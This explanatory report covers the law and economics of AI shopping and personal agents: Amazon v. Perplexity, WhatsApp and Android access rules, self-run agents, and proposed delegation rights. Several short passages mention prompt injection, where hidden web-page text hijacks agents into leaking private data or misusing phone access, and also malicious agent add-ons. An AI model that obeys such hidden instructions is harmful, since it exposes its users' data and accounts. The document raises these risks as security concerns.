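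The accusation could still revive the hacking claims. The panel limited its decision to an account in which Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. If Amazon can prove that they do, it will have the "different record" on which the panel said it hadn't ruled. Otherwise, Amazon will have difficulty overcoming the panel's reasoning about access in the lower court.

Perplexity doesn't seem to have answered this accusation in public. During the appeal, it argued that the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by Comet's users, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. In May, it told the court that building a browser and responding automatically to users' prompts didn't make it an intentional intruder, according to MLex's *Perplexity says Amazon's case over AI agent a misfit* (2026). Neither statement addresses evidence that Perplexity's servers behaved differently from how it had described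 them.

No court appears to have ruled on the amended complaint by early December. By then, Amazon and Meta had begun to discuss ending the Muse block, so a court may never have to rule on that block.

### Would the ruling cover an agent on the provider's servers?

Many agents don't work like Comet. OpenAI's dots run on cloud computers, so when a dot opens a shop's website, the request may come from a machine OpenAI controls while the customer's computer is switched off. The table compares this arrangement with the cases the panel discussed. BrandTotal, the defendant in a 2022 case, made a browser extension that recorded the data Facebook sent to people who had installed it.

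| Software | What it did | Whose computer contacted the site | Result under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power Ventures | Caused messages to be sent on Facebook | Power's, by implication | Liable for continuing after Facebook's letter |
| BrandTotal's extension | Recorded what Facebook had already sent to the user | The user's | No liability for this collection |
| Comet's Assistant | Clicked through Amazon at the user's request | The user's | Amazon unlikely to win |
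| Agent on the provider's servers | Clicks through the site at the user's request | The provider's | Undecided |

A company suing the provider of a cloud agent would have two advantages that Amazon lacked. First, the provider's own computer requests the pages, which looks much more like entering the site than receiving a screenshot does. Second, the facts are closer to *Power Ventures*, which is still the law in the Ninth Circuit. Amazon argued in December 2025 that Comet's agent exists on Perplexity's system and does the sending and receiving, even if it works through the customer's computer (MLex's *Amazon files reply supporting injunction in US case against Perplexity AI* (2025)). The panel rejected that description of Comet, but it would fit a cloud agent quite well.

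The provider could reply that its agent is still a tool and that the customer gave the order. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman cites the Cablevision case, in which a company used its own equipment to record television programmes for its subscribers. The court held that the subscribers made the copies because they had pressed the button. That was a copyright case, so it doesn't decide what "access" means, but it shows that a court can treat the customer as the one acting even when the machine belongs to the company. The panel's worry about making criminals of shoppers also applies wherever the agent runs.

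The provider of a cloud agent should therefore expect less protection than Perplexity received, though it might still win. A customer's legal position then depends on whose computer requests the page, which she may not know. Two agents could buy her the same kettle from the same account, and the provider of one could be liable for hacking because its computer requested the page. The legal case is strongest for an agent that she runs entirely on her own machine, since no provider receives screenshots or sends instructions.

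### What a company can still do

Contract law is the most obvious alternative to hacking law. A customer normally accepts a shop's terms when she opens an account, so the shop can close her account if she breaks them. It could also sue her, but suing customers over their purchases would bring bad publicity and very little money. United's ban on agents is also in its contract terms, so it doesn't depend on showing that anyone hacked the airline's website.

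A contract is harder to enforce against the agent's provider, which may never have agreed to it. A court might still hold the provider to the site's terms if the provider visited the site itself and knew about them. In 2021, for example, a federal court in Texas ordered the travel site Kiwi.com to stop selling Southwest's tickets in breach of Southwest's website terms. Perplexity could argue that only Comet's users visit Amazon. Amazon could then try to show that Perplexity knowingly induced those users to break their contracts, which is a separate tort. A warning letter would be useful evidence that the provider knew about the terms.

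Trespass to chattels, the tort of interfering with movable property, including computers, gives a company only limited help in keeping agents out. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee had sent critical emails to thousands of Intel's staff. California's highest court held that this wasn't trespass because the emails hadn't damaged the company's computers or impaired how they worked. One agent buying a kettle wouldn't either, but thousands of agents that each open hundreds of pages might, and the company would have to show the effect on its servers. It would also face the question from the Perplexity case again, because the requests might come from its customers' computers and not the provider's.

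Goldman points to another case that might help companies, in which Ticketmaster won in 2007 against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce seats. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers operated the software while RMG helped, for example by passing their requests through many internet addresses to make them harder to block. On the panel's reasoning, Ticketmaster might have had to pursue the brokers rather than RMG. But Ticketmaster relied on several legal theories, so the case may mean that Amazon should win against Perplexity on different grounds. Goldman expects courts to look closely at how much a provider does for its users, which would make the results inconsistent and the cases expensive to defend.

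A company can also simply block agents. The panel refused to help Amazon keep the Assistant out but didn't order Amazon to let it in. The mildest method is a robots.txt file, which lists the programs a site doesn't want. Amazon has listed two OpenAI bots in its file, but programs can ignore the file, and it isn't legally binding, as eMarketer's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* explains. Refusing an agent's requests or suspending the accounts that use it is more effective if the company can recognise the agent. A company that admits agents only through its published tools can block one more easily, by declining to issue a token.

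Perplexity got around Amazon's barrier within a day, and the August ruling makes it harder for a company to use the CFAA against a provider that does this. The customer may be more exposed, because if she is the one entering Amazon's computers, Amazon could argue that she lacks permission once she has read its pop-up. Goldman asks whether Amazon could bring hacking claims against users. The panel's remarks about Congress suggest that judges would resist such claims, but it didn't have to decide the point.

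### The arguments for each side

Amazon argues that shopping agents, like other apps that buy from businesses for customers, should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants and online travel agencies do with airlines. A restaurant has a fair interest in who delivers its food, because diners may blame it if a meal arrives cold. Similarly, Amazon could have to handle the complaint when an agent orders the wrong item.

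The comparison is a good argument about what the rules should be, but it doesn't show that companies already have this right. Delivery apps used to list restaurants without asking, and California had to pass a law, in force since 2021, to make them get the restaurant's agreement. Airlines have repeatedly sued travel sites, including Kiwi.com, that sold their seats without permission. A delivery app also advertises the restaurant's menu to the public and takes the order itself, whereas a customer's agent uses an account she already has. In that respect the agent is more like a friend she sends to collect her dinner, though the same agent may serve millions of people.

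Amazon's security argument is stronger in general than it was in court. In its complaint, quoted by Educated Guesswork, Amazon says that agents can act inside password-protected accounts and should identify themselves so it can check that they pose no risk to customers. The panel was right that Amazon had little evidence about its own shop, but experiments have shown that hidden instructions can make agents send private information to strangers. Amazon can't watch for this if it can't tell which visitors are agents.

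Perplexity's supporters were mainly concerned with how far the hacking laws should reach. ACLU and Knight First Amendment Institute's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) urged the court to reject Amazon's broader reading of the laws, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. The danger in that reading is that if a letter from a website to a software maker were enough to turn the software's use into hacking, a company could use the criminal law to enforce its business preferences against an ad blocker, a price-comparison tool or a browser that a disabled customer relies on, as well as against a shopping agent.

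This is a good reason to keep the dispute out of criminal law, but not a reason to let every agent in. Goldman also sees drawbacks in contract law. If websites write more and more barriers into their terms, people could break those terms without realising, or have to check whether they are allowed on each site before visiting it. Yet Amazon had stated its wishes clearly, and site owners need some power to keep out attackers, though Goldman expects owners to claim more of that power than they need.

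Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves is easier to defend than its demand for a veto over their access, since identification helps with fraud, security and complaints whatever the company's motives. But an agent that identifies itself is easy to block, so providers have little reason to identify their agents unless they can expect access in return. Neither hacking law nor contract law gives identified agents a right of access, although some proposed statutes would.

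## Does a customer's own agent reduce platform power or move it?

If customers' agents gain access to shops like Amazon, those shops will lose some control over what people see and buy. Some of that control may go to the agent's provider instead of the customer, since the provider may now rank her options and remember what she likes. The provider may in turn depend on another company's phones or messaging service.

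### The case for "agent advocates"

Kapoor and colleagues classify agents by whose interests they serve. A "platform agent" serves the company that controls it, which is either a platform or a firm trying to become one. An "agent advocate" acts only for its user. Amazon's Rufus is a platform agent, but a customer's own agent can be one too if it comes from a company like OpenAI, which Kapoor and colleagues count among the firms that want to become platforms. They treat the two types as the ends of a continuum, so many real agents will fall somewhere in between.

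Their model for an advocate is a lawyer, who represents one side. Today's platforms deal with both sides, work for themselves and decide how the two sides can meet. eBay, for example, stops users from sharing contact details, which would let them trade without eBay.

People can still bypass a platform if they make the effort. A guest who liked an Airbnb flat can arrange the next stay directly with the owner, and a careful shopper can read reviews elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues expect people to do this less once a platform's agent handles such tasks for them, which would give the platform more control over their choices. An agent that browses the news for someone also determines what she reads and how it is presented. A platform could also build its rules into the agent, which would then refuse a forbidden action before the user had tried it.

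They think platform agents will win by default. The large platforms already have the users, the data and billions invested in AI, and they can buy or undercut small competitors.

An agent advocate could help in ways that no single company's assistant would. It could do the tedious work of moving a customer to a new service, combine her social media feeds into one, or run a group chat whose members use different messaging apps. Services normally have to agree on a common standard before their users can talk to each other, but here the users' agents would make the connection. If that worked, a customer could leave a messaging app and still talk to the friends who stayed, so she would no longer have her strongest reason to keep using it.

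Kapoor and colleagues also describe a new way to pay for articles. The agent reads an article, decides whether it is worth the price and, if it isn't, provably forgets it, so the publisher loses nothing. This seems further off than the other ideas, because the publisher would have to trust the proof.

Most of these benefits depend on access. An agent can't link two messaging apps if one of them shuts it out.

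### How the agent provider could become the new gatekeeper

The main objection to relying on customers' own agents is that the agent's provider could end up in the platform's old position, because it ranks the options, stores what the agent remembers about the customer and can charge companies that want to reach her. Kapoor and colleagues raise much of this themselves. They warn that firms building these agents will face the same pressure to make money as platforms do, and that a firm that starts out loyal to its users may later change direction.

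They reply that agents can escape the network effects that protect today's platforms, and that a user-centred firm can build one on its own. This is a fair answer to the worry that such agents will never get started, but it doesn't explain why a provider would stay loyal to its customers once it had hundreds of millions of them. Their proposals for public computing power and freely available models address this problem better, because customers could then leave for an agent that no large company controls.

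Competition between providers would solve only part of the problem. Suppose a shop earns £6 on each order, and a fifth of its potential customers shop only through one agent. That agent's provider could demand most of the £6 on any order the shop would otherwise lose. A rival provider can't undercut the fee, because those customers don't use its agent. Economists call this a competitive bottleneck. The providers compete hard for customers, perhaps by giving the agent away, and recover the money from shops, which may then raise their prices.

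The bottleneck is weaker if customers use two agents or still visit the shop themselves. But an agent's memory of a customer gives her a reason to keep using only that agent.

Even so, a customer could be better off when this power moves. If providers have to compete for her, they might give her better advice than the shop would. The shop has less to gain, because it may end up paying a fee to OpenAI instead of Amazon.

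### Closed gardens or an open web

Rothschild and colleagues distinguish limits on what agents can say to each other from limits on which agents they are allowed to talk to. Language models have largely removed the first kind, since two agents can now discuss a request that no web form was designed to handle. The second kind depends on business decisions, which could lead to either of two futures.

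In one scenario, a few firms give customers agents at no charge but restrict which companies' agents they can deal with, much as app stores limit which apps a phone can run. Rothschild and colleagues call these "agentic walled gardens". A garden's owner can remove fraudulent businesses, publish ratings and perhaps insure customers against an agent's mistakes. It can also take a large share of each sale. A customer might need separate agents for work and home because the two gardens don't connect.

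Rothschild and colleagues describe a "web of agents" in which customers and businesses run their own agents, and any agent can deal with any other, as any browser can open any website. They expect it to bring more competition and new products, but many companies and governments would first have to agree on standards for finding, trusting and securing agents.

An open web could still have gatekeepers, because a customer's agent would need a service to help it find the right plumber among thousands. Rothschild and colleagues think paid placement is very likely wherever a few such services dominate, even on an open web. They also expect platforms to survive by offering insurance, settling disputes and vouching for sellers, though with lower profits if customers can switch easily.

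Kapoor and colleagues propose "clearinghouses", independent services that would check transactions between agents for fraud and collusion. They don't think clearinghouses would turn into new platforms, because each would do only one job. But they compare them to payment systems, and card networks have become powerful by doing roughly one job. The EU has capped some card fees since 2015 because shops had little choice but to accept the cards.

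So far, the standards are fairly open, but companies' access to customers is more restricted. Any company can publish tools through MCP, while OpenAI decides which plugins ChatGPT lists and suggests. Rothschild and colleagues give the earlier example of Meta, which in March 2025 launched free service agents for businesses on Facebook and Instagram. Only users of Meta's own platforms could reach these agents.

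### How agent providers earn their money

An agent provider can charge its customers a subscription, sell adverts or take a fee from shops, and each gives it a different reason to misuse its position. A provider funded by subscriptions gains little by favouring one shop over another, but a lot by making itself hard to leave. Adverts give a provider a reason to influence what customers notice, and fees give it a reason to send them to the shops that pay.

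OpenAI has used all three. It sells ChatGPT subscriptions, and in January 2026 it announced a test of adverts for American users on the free and Go plans. It promised that adverts wouldn't influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers wouldn't see people's conversations. Pouryousef and colleagues cite an audit of ChatGPT's adverts whose findings are consistent with the first promise.

When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in 2025, it said that shops would pay a small fee on each completed purchase and that products with Instant Checkout would get no preference in the results. But when several shops sold the same product, OpenAI did count Instant Checkout in ranking them, so the promise seems to have covered only which products ChatGPT recommended.

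Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would stay free of adverts, and that it would explain its reasons if it reconsidered. The company relies on subscriptions and business customers, so its main temptation is to lock customers in. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising in their other services. Even if their agents carried no adverts, both firms would have a reason to keep customers using the services that do.

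Customers can't easily check any of these promises. Suppose two shops sell the same kettle for £30, and one pays the agent provider 2 percent of each sale. If a customer's agent picks that shop, she loses nothing obvious and the provider earns 60p, which adds up to £6 million over ten million such purchases. The shop that doesn't pay loses sales and sees fewer customers arriving, but can't tell why.

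### WhatsApp's ban on rival assistants

A provider also needs a way to reach its customers, and WhatsApp is an important one in much of Europe. Companies connect to it through the WhatsApp Business API, which an airline might use to answer a passenger's question. General-purpose assistants could use the API too, so a customer could message ChatGPT and her friends in the same app.

On 15 October 2025 Meta changed the terms of WhatsApp, which it owns. According to PPC Land, the new terms excluded companies that offered AI as their "primary functionality". Meta barred new services immediately and gave existing ones until 15 January 2026 to leave, but kept its own assistant, Meta AI, on WhatsApp. Under these terms, an airline, which mainly sells flights, could presumably keep its assistant there, but the customer's own agent had to leave.

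Italy's competition authority acted first. It was already investigating Meta for giving Meta AI a prominent place inside WhatsApp. On 24 December it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms immediately because they might seriously and irreparably harm competition before the investigation ended (Italian Competition Authority, *A576*, 2025). PPC Land reported that Italy has 37 million WhatsApp users.

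The European Commission took up the case for the other countries of the European Economic Area. In March 2026 Meta let rival assistants back into WhatsApp for a fee, and in May it offered them a free month, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*. Neither offer satisfied the Commission. On 9 June it gave Meta five working days to restore the free access that assistants had before October 2025, and it can fine Meta up to 10 percent of annual turnover for disobeying, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026).

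In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, the Commission's competition chief, Ribera (2026), argued that the fee was high enough to keep rivals out as effectively as the ban. She said Meta only had to return to its earlier practice. The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first.

*EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and complained that some of the world's largest companies would get a paid product free while many European businesses paid for it. The complaint has some merit, because an assistant that chats all day probably uses more of WhatsApp's capacity than an airline that answers a few questions, and OpenAI can afford to pay. But a modest fee would have dealt with that. Ribera gave no figures for the fee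 Meta charged, so it is hard to judge from her remarks how far it exceeded a modest one.

Meta also argued that assistants didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified keeping them out. The Commission rejected both arguments in the full text of its decision, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The first argument is more plausible for ChatGPT, which has a widely used app of its own, than for smaller services such as Luzia and Poke. A ban like Meta's could therefore protect the largest agent providers from new competitors, even though it also shuts those providers out of WhatsApp.

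Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it. The court doesn't seem to have ruled as of early December. An appeal doesn't automatically suspend the order.

The order may help agents less on other platforms, because it rests partly on a provisional finding that WhatsApp had a dominant position and that Meta had closed a service it previously kept open. A platform that had never admitted outside assistants could argue that it had taken nothing away, so some platforms may decide it is safer never to admit them.

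Meta has been on both sides of this argument. It kept other firms' assistants out of WhatsApp. Less than a year later, Amazon told Meta to remove Amazon's shop from Muse, and Meta declined.

### Who may use the phone's own functions

An agent on a phone also depends on the company that makes the operating system. Suppose the customer with the cancelled flight has an Android phone and prefers another firm's agent to Google's Gemini. Four kinds of access would make that agent much more useful:

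- With voice activation, she could start it by speaking, without finding and opening an app.
- With access to the phone's context, it could see the cancellation notice on her screen.
- If it could act across apps, it could check her calendar and then change the booking in the airline's app.
- If it could use the AI models already on the phone, it might read her calendar without sending it to a server.

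All four are among the functions Google must open to rivals in the EU, according to BTW Media. Android runs on about 60 percent of the EU's smartphones (TechSpot, *The EU is forcing Google to give rival AI assistants the same*, 2026).

The requirement comes from the Digital Markets Act, which obliges Google to give developers free and effective access to features that Android controls. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify what this meant for 11 features that matter to AI services, and it adopted its final decision on 16 July (European Commission, *Alphabet specification proceedings*). The aim is to give competitors the same access to these features as Gemini has (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). Google must include most of the changes in Android 18 by 1 August 2027.

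Google objects that opening these functions could expose sensitive data and weaken security. The concern is serious because an agent that can read the screen and operate any app could do a great deal of damage if hidden text on a web page took it over. The Commission allowed Google to screen rivals for security and privacy risks before giving them access, according to TechCentral.ie's *EU forces Google to open up Android and its search engine*.

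That concession gives Google back some of its control. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) finds the decision more flexible than the April draft. Five features are now "restricted", so a rival needs a certificate to use them, and Google runs the certification scheme. Zhang and Xu prefer independent auditors because of this sort of conflict of interest. How much control Google regains will depend largely on how quickly it issues certificates and how easily a rival can challenge a refusal.

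A second decision on the same day requires Google to share anonymised search data, including what people searched for and clicked on, with other search engines. Chatbots that search the web can qualify to receive it. They may use the data only to improve their search, so it won't help them learn about individual customers, but it could make them less dependent on Google's search.

Apple and Google have responded differently to the same law. In July, MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* (2026) reported that, because of the rules on equal access, iOS 27 would launch in the EU without Apple's new Siri AI. The Commission has rejected Apple's accusations over the delay, according to Agence Europe. Google put Gemini into Android first and dealt with the regulators afterwards.

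A duty of equal access requires a company to give rivals what its own assistant gets, so the company can comply by withholding a function from every assistant, including its own. An iPhone owner in the EU might then have neither Apple's new assistant nor a rival with the same powers. Holding out would make Apple's phones less attractive compared with Android phones that have working agents.

If the Android decision works as intended, it will reduce Google's power over its rivals, but it won't make those rivals act in their users' interests. A customer who replaces Gemini with ChatGPT gains a real choice, but both companies are very large, and the one she picks will see more of what she does on her phone.

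### Running the agent yourself

A customer who wants to depend on neither company can run an agent herself. The best-known software for this is OpenClaw, a free, open-source program that became popular in early 2026. It runs on the customer's computer, stores its memory there in plain text files, and takes instructions through messaging apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. No agent provider can sell adverts in it or delete her history.

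OpenClaw still needs a language model. Most people would rent one from a firm such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which receives whatever the agent sends to the model and can change the terms. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped covering OpenClaw use under ordinary Claude subscriptions, so customers had to pay extra for it. Kapoor and colleagues called this sort of dependence "too fragile a foundation" and argued that agent advocates need models whose weights anyone can download.

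In 2025 they expected Google and Meta to use their licences to forbid agents that drew revenue away from their platforms, and doubted that customers' own devices would be able to run a good enough model any time soon. Both predictions now look too pessimistic. Google released Gemma 4 under a licence that allows almost any use, and its 31-billion-parameter version did best in Liu's tests of personal agents, though it needs more memory than most household laptops have. Google could refuse to release the next version on the same terms, but it can't take back the copies people already have.

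The table compares the companies that an agent depends on under four arrangements.

| | Large provider's agent | Small provider's agent | Self-run, rented model | Self-run, downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Usually the provider's own | Often another firm's | Model maker's | Customer's copy |
| Memory | Provider holds it | Provider holds it | Customer holds it, model maker sees extracts | Customer holds it |
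| Phone functions | Google or Apple | Google or Apple | Google or Apple | Google or Apple |
| Access through WhatsApp | Meta | Meta | Meta | Meta |
| Shops and airlines | Each company decides | Each company decides | Each company decides | Each company decides |

Running the agent herself changes the first two rows but not the other three. United's ban applies to her agent as much as to OpenAI's. She may even be in a worse position than a large provider, which can negotiate with Amazon or apply for Google's certificate. The Commission's WhatsApp order might not help her either, because it covers the interface for businesses, while OpenClaw usually connects as an extra device on the customer's own account. Meta might therefore still be able to suspend her account for using unofficial software.

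A customer who runs her own agent also takes on its upkeep and risk. An agent that can read her files and run commands on her machine can do more harm than one confined to a provider's server. In early 2026, security researchers found hundreds of malicious add-ons in OpenClaw's public directory, some of which stole passwords. They also found thousands of OpenClaw installations that strangers could reach over the internet. A provider can employ people to look for such problems, but a customer on her own may not discover one until fraudulent charges appear on her card.

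She can reduce the risk by giving the agent a separate computer and email account, read-only access where possible, and a payment card with a low limit. But each precaution takes effort and removes some of the convenience that made the agent attractive. For most people, a hosted agent is probably the safer choice for now, even though it gives them less control.

Self-run agents could still help people who never install one. Kapoor and colleagues don't expect many customers to build their own, but they expect small firms to use open models to build agents for them. If a large provider began letting companies pay to be recommended, such a firm could offer an honest alternative without spending billions on a model. It would still need Google, Apple and Meta to let it reach its customers, and it would have to persuade those customers to give up what their old agent had learned about them.

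## What rules would protect the customer's choice, and who answers for mistakes?

A small firm with an honest agent can do little for its customers if shops and airlines keep it out. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, propose three principles for deciding when a company may do that:

- Delegation: a customer who is entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent she has authorised.
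- Transparency: companies should disclose which agents they admit, which they block and why. Agents should identify themselves and show who authorised them.
- Proportional restriction: a company should restrict agents only to deal with a concrete risk, and only by the mildest means that works.

Two of the six authors, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar, also joined Kapoor in making the case for agent advocates. Matthew Boulos works for the AI company Imbue. They argue from the consumer's side and don't try to balance every interest.

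### When a company could block an agent

The case for delegation starts with an analogy to people who act for others. A relative who makes medical decisions for an unconscious patient uses the patient's rights and needs none of her own, and Pattison and colleagues think an agent in a customer's account is in the same position. Companies often forbid customers to lend their accounts to other people, but those borrowers would otherwise have to pay for the service, and an AI agent would never have been a paying customer.

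That is true of the agent but not of its provider, which could learn from millions of purchases what sells and at what price. Pattison and colleagues would consider it a breach of the customer's authorisation to also collect training data. Their argument is therefore strongest if the law also limits what providers do with ordinary purchase records.

The United States might not need a new law to require transparency, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already act against deceptive practices. A company that sells a subscription and then secretly slows down the subscriber's agent may be misleading her. That authority wouldn't help against the bans at United and Amazon, because both companies have stated them openly.

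To satisfy the third principle, a restriction would have to address a real risk, be the least restrictive way to do so, and do more good than harm. The company would need evidence, such as past incidents or safety test results. Pattison and colleagues accept server load, fraud, safety, other people's privacy and illegal conduct as possible reasons for a restriction. In exceptional cases, they would also let a site such as a support group keep agents out so that its members can talk to other people. They reject restrictions that are based on speculative fears or meant to lock in customers' data or protect a company from competition.

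By this standard, Amazon's complaint that Muse didn't identify itself was valid, but its complaint about personalisation wasn't. United would have trouble defending a ban that covers even browsers whose actions the passenger approves one by one. It would have to show that such browsers cause harm that signed requests and a final confirmation couldn't prevent.

### Server load and lost advertising

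Platforms have told Pattison and colleagues that one request to an agent can produce 20 times as much traffic as a person would. But agents account for little of the total traffic so far. On websites that use the internet company Cloudflare, programs collecting training data, which the three principles wouldn't protect, produced up to 32 times as much traffic as users' agents did in 2025.

A shop can usually manage the load from agents with a limit or a fee. Suppose a person opens 10 pages for each order, an agent opens 200, and each page costs the shop a hundredth of a penny to serve. Serving pages for the agent's order costs 2p, which the shop could charge to the agent's provider. The shop could also publish a search tool that returns the same information in one request.

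Lost advertising is a bigger problem. The shop in the earlier example lost £2 of advertising income on each order from an agent, a hundred times the cost of serving the pages. Pattison and colleagues suggest that this may not be a legitimate reason to block agents, because people can lawfully use ad blockers and an agent has much the same effect. But websites can generally turn away visitors who use ad blockers, and some do. So the comparison supports letting customers use agents, but it doesn't show that shops must serve them.

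They also find the complaint unconvincing when it comes from large platforms, which publishers accuse of showing their work without sending them readers. They would allow "cost-based restrictions" for independent publishers, whose income could collapse before anything replaces it. It isn't clear why lost advertising should count as a cost for a newspaper but not for a shop. Market power might justify stricter rules for shops, but a small shop has no more of it than a newspaper does.

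If shops had to admit agents without compensation, they would probably recover some of the £2 by raising prices, so customers who don't mind adverts would pay more. That may still be worthwhile if agents find everyone better products, but the principle of proportional restriction doesn't settle who should pay.

### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

On 29 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner's office published a discussion draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), that would give American customers a right to delegate. It would apply to online services with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States in any month of the previous year. The kinds of service it lists include shops, social media, personal finance and AI services. Amazon would qualify, and ChatGPT almost certainly would too, in which case OpenAI would have to let a customer's other agents into her ChatGPT account.

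The Act might not help the customer with the cancelled flight. *AI AGENT Act* (2026), a summary of the draft from Senator Mark Warner's office, lists travel booking among the uses the Act is meant to cover. But United flew about 174 million passengers in 2024, or fewer than 15 million a month, so it would probably fall below the threshold unless members of its loyalty programme count as customers.

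On a large enough platform, a customer could appoint agents to shop, post and change her account settings on the same terms as she could herself. The platform would have to maintain an interface for these agents on "fair, reasonable, and nondiscriminatory terms". If it connected its own agent to the service, it would have to offer competing agents an equivalent connection. The platform couldn't redesign the interface to shut competing agents out.

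Every agent provider, including a customer who runs an agent only for herself, would first have to register with the FTC. Providers could vouch for themselves at registration, and independent bodies could certify those that wanted stronger proof of compliance. This is a looser version of the certified delegation that Zhang and Xu propose, because an agent wouldn't need a certificate to gain access.

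A platform could still refuse an agent if:

- its provider hadn't registered;
- it repeatedly helped with fraud or other malicious activity;
- the customer had withdrawn her permission;
- it didn't meet the platform's own security and privacy standards.

The last exception gives platforms the most discretion. They would have to file their standards with the FTC, report each refusal and give the provider time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days. A provider could appeal to the FTC, but its agent would stay blocked during the appeal, and the draft sets no deadline for a decision. A platform could therefore keep a competitor out for the whole Christmas season, even if it eventually lost the appeal.

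| Reason to restrict an agent | Pattison and colleagues | Warner's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Server load | Yes, by the mildest means | Limits or fees in proportion to cost |
| Fraud | Yes, with evidence | Yes, if repeated or under filed security standards |
| Other people's privacy | Yes, with evidence | Yes, under filed privacy standards |
| A space meant for people | In exceptional cases | No stated exception |
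| Lost advertising | Probably not | Unclear |
| Protecting the platform's own agent | No | No |

It is unclear whether access fees could cover lost advertising revenue. Fees must be "reasonably proportional to the cost, complexity, and risk" of providing access, and Amazon would presumably argue that lost advertising is a cost. A provider could ask the FTC to review the fee, so the agency might end up deciding how much of Amazon's advertising business to protect.

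Warner introduced the bill in the Senate on 21 July. The official record, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), lists no other sponsor and shows that it went to the Commerce Committee. The bill doesn't seem to have advanced since. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill, as introduced, doesn't address agents that operate the customer's own browser as if they were the customer. The bill would instead give agents a separate means of access. Perplexity's Comet could use it, but if Comet kept clicking through Amazon's ordinary pages, its legal position would still depend on the courts.

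As of July 2026, Pattison and colleagues knew of no state legislation on agents. Rules elsewhere cover part of the problem. The EU's Digital Markets Act opens some of the largest firms' systems to competitors, but it gives shoppers no general right to send an agent. Australia passed a law in 2024 that lets accredited firms take actions for a customer, such as making a payment or switching supplier, once the government has approved that type of action. Banking has the longest experience with such rules.

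### What happened when bank customers shared their passwords

Budgeting apps had this problem long before shopping agents did. An app needed to see a customer's transactions, but her bank offered no way to connect. So she gave the app her bank password, and a firm called a data aggregator logged in as her and copied the figures from the page. The bank couldn't easily tell the aggregator from a thief, and the aggregator could see everything in her account.

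An authorised connection replaces the password with an access token that covers only the accounts the customer chooses to share. Since 2018, banks in the EU have had to let a licensed firm read a customer's payment account or start a payment from it with her consent, and they can't insist on a contract with the firm first.

American customers have a weaker version of this right. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires banks to give customers their account data on request, under rules from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The CFPB didn't finish its rule until October 2024, and the first banks were due to comply in April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data*. The rule barred banks from charging for the data. Banking groups sued to block it.

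By May 2025, under new leadership, the CFPB was calling its own rule unlawful. JPMorgan Chase then moved to charge aggregators large fees, and within weeks the CFPB decided to revise the rule instead of abandoning it. Banking Dive attributes the change to lobbyists who linked the fees to the Trump administration's enthusiasm for cryptocurrency. Payments Dive reported that a judge paused the banks' lawsuit while the agency reconsidered the rule.

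Part of the dispute is over who may act for a customer. The Dodd-Frank Act defines a consumer to include an "agent, trustee or representative", and the CFPB asked for comments on what that phrase means, according to American Banker's *CFPB revamps 1033 open banking rule with new focus on fees*. If the phrase covers any firm the customer chooses, a budgeting app qualifies, and an AI agent probably does too. If it covers only those with a legal duty to put the customer's interests first, as trustees have, many apps would lose their right to the data unless they took on that duty.

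The other part of the dispute is over who pays. Banks say that fees support the upkeep of the connections and let the market decide what they are worth, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Data Fees Take Center Stage in Open Banking Battle* (2025). FDATA, a trade group for financial technology firms, wants to keep the ban on fees. JPMorgan, the largest American bank, signed agreements with aggregators that include fees before the regulator had decided whether it could charge them.

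The April 2026 deadline passed with the rule frozen, though large banks kept signing deals to connect with apps (American Banker, *On the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux*, 2026). In August, the CFPB sent a new proposal to the White House for review, generally one of the last steps before publication (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review*, 2026). The agency was reportedly moving to lift the ban on fees (PYMNTS, *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center*, 2026). Experts expected either the banks or the technology firms to sue, depending on the details (Berry, *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, 2026). The proposal must still go through public comment after it is published, so a final rule is probably some way off.

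Sixteen years after Congress created the right, American banks and apps are still arguing about who can use it and at what price. Shopping agents would be a harder case because shopping sites, unlike banks, depend on selling adverts. Warner's draft at least includes a test for fees from the start. But a small agent provider may run out of money during a long dispute over fees, while a firm as large as Plaid, the best-known aggregator, can keep negotiating.

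### A duty of loyalty for agents

Access won't help the customer much if her agent serves someone else's interests. Warner's draft would bar an agent from benefiting itself at the customer's expense, causing her foreseeable harm, or acting against her instructions or reasonable expectations. The agent couldn't use her data for advertising or profiling, or hand her authority to another firm's agent without her specific permission. A provider couldn't use its terms of service to avoid these duties.

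In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) traces this part of the draft to "information fiduciaries", a concept the legal scholars Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain proposed for digital platforms. A fiduciary must legally put another person's interests first. Doctors and lawyers learn a lot about the people they serve and may not exploit that knowledge, and Balkin and Zittrain argued that platforms should accept similar limits.

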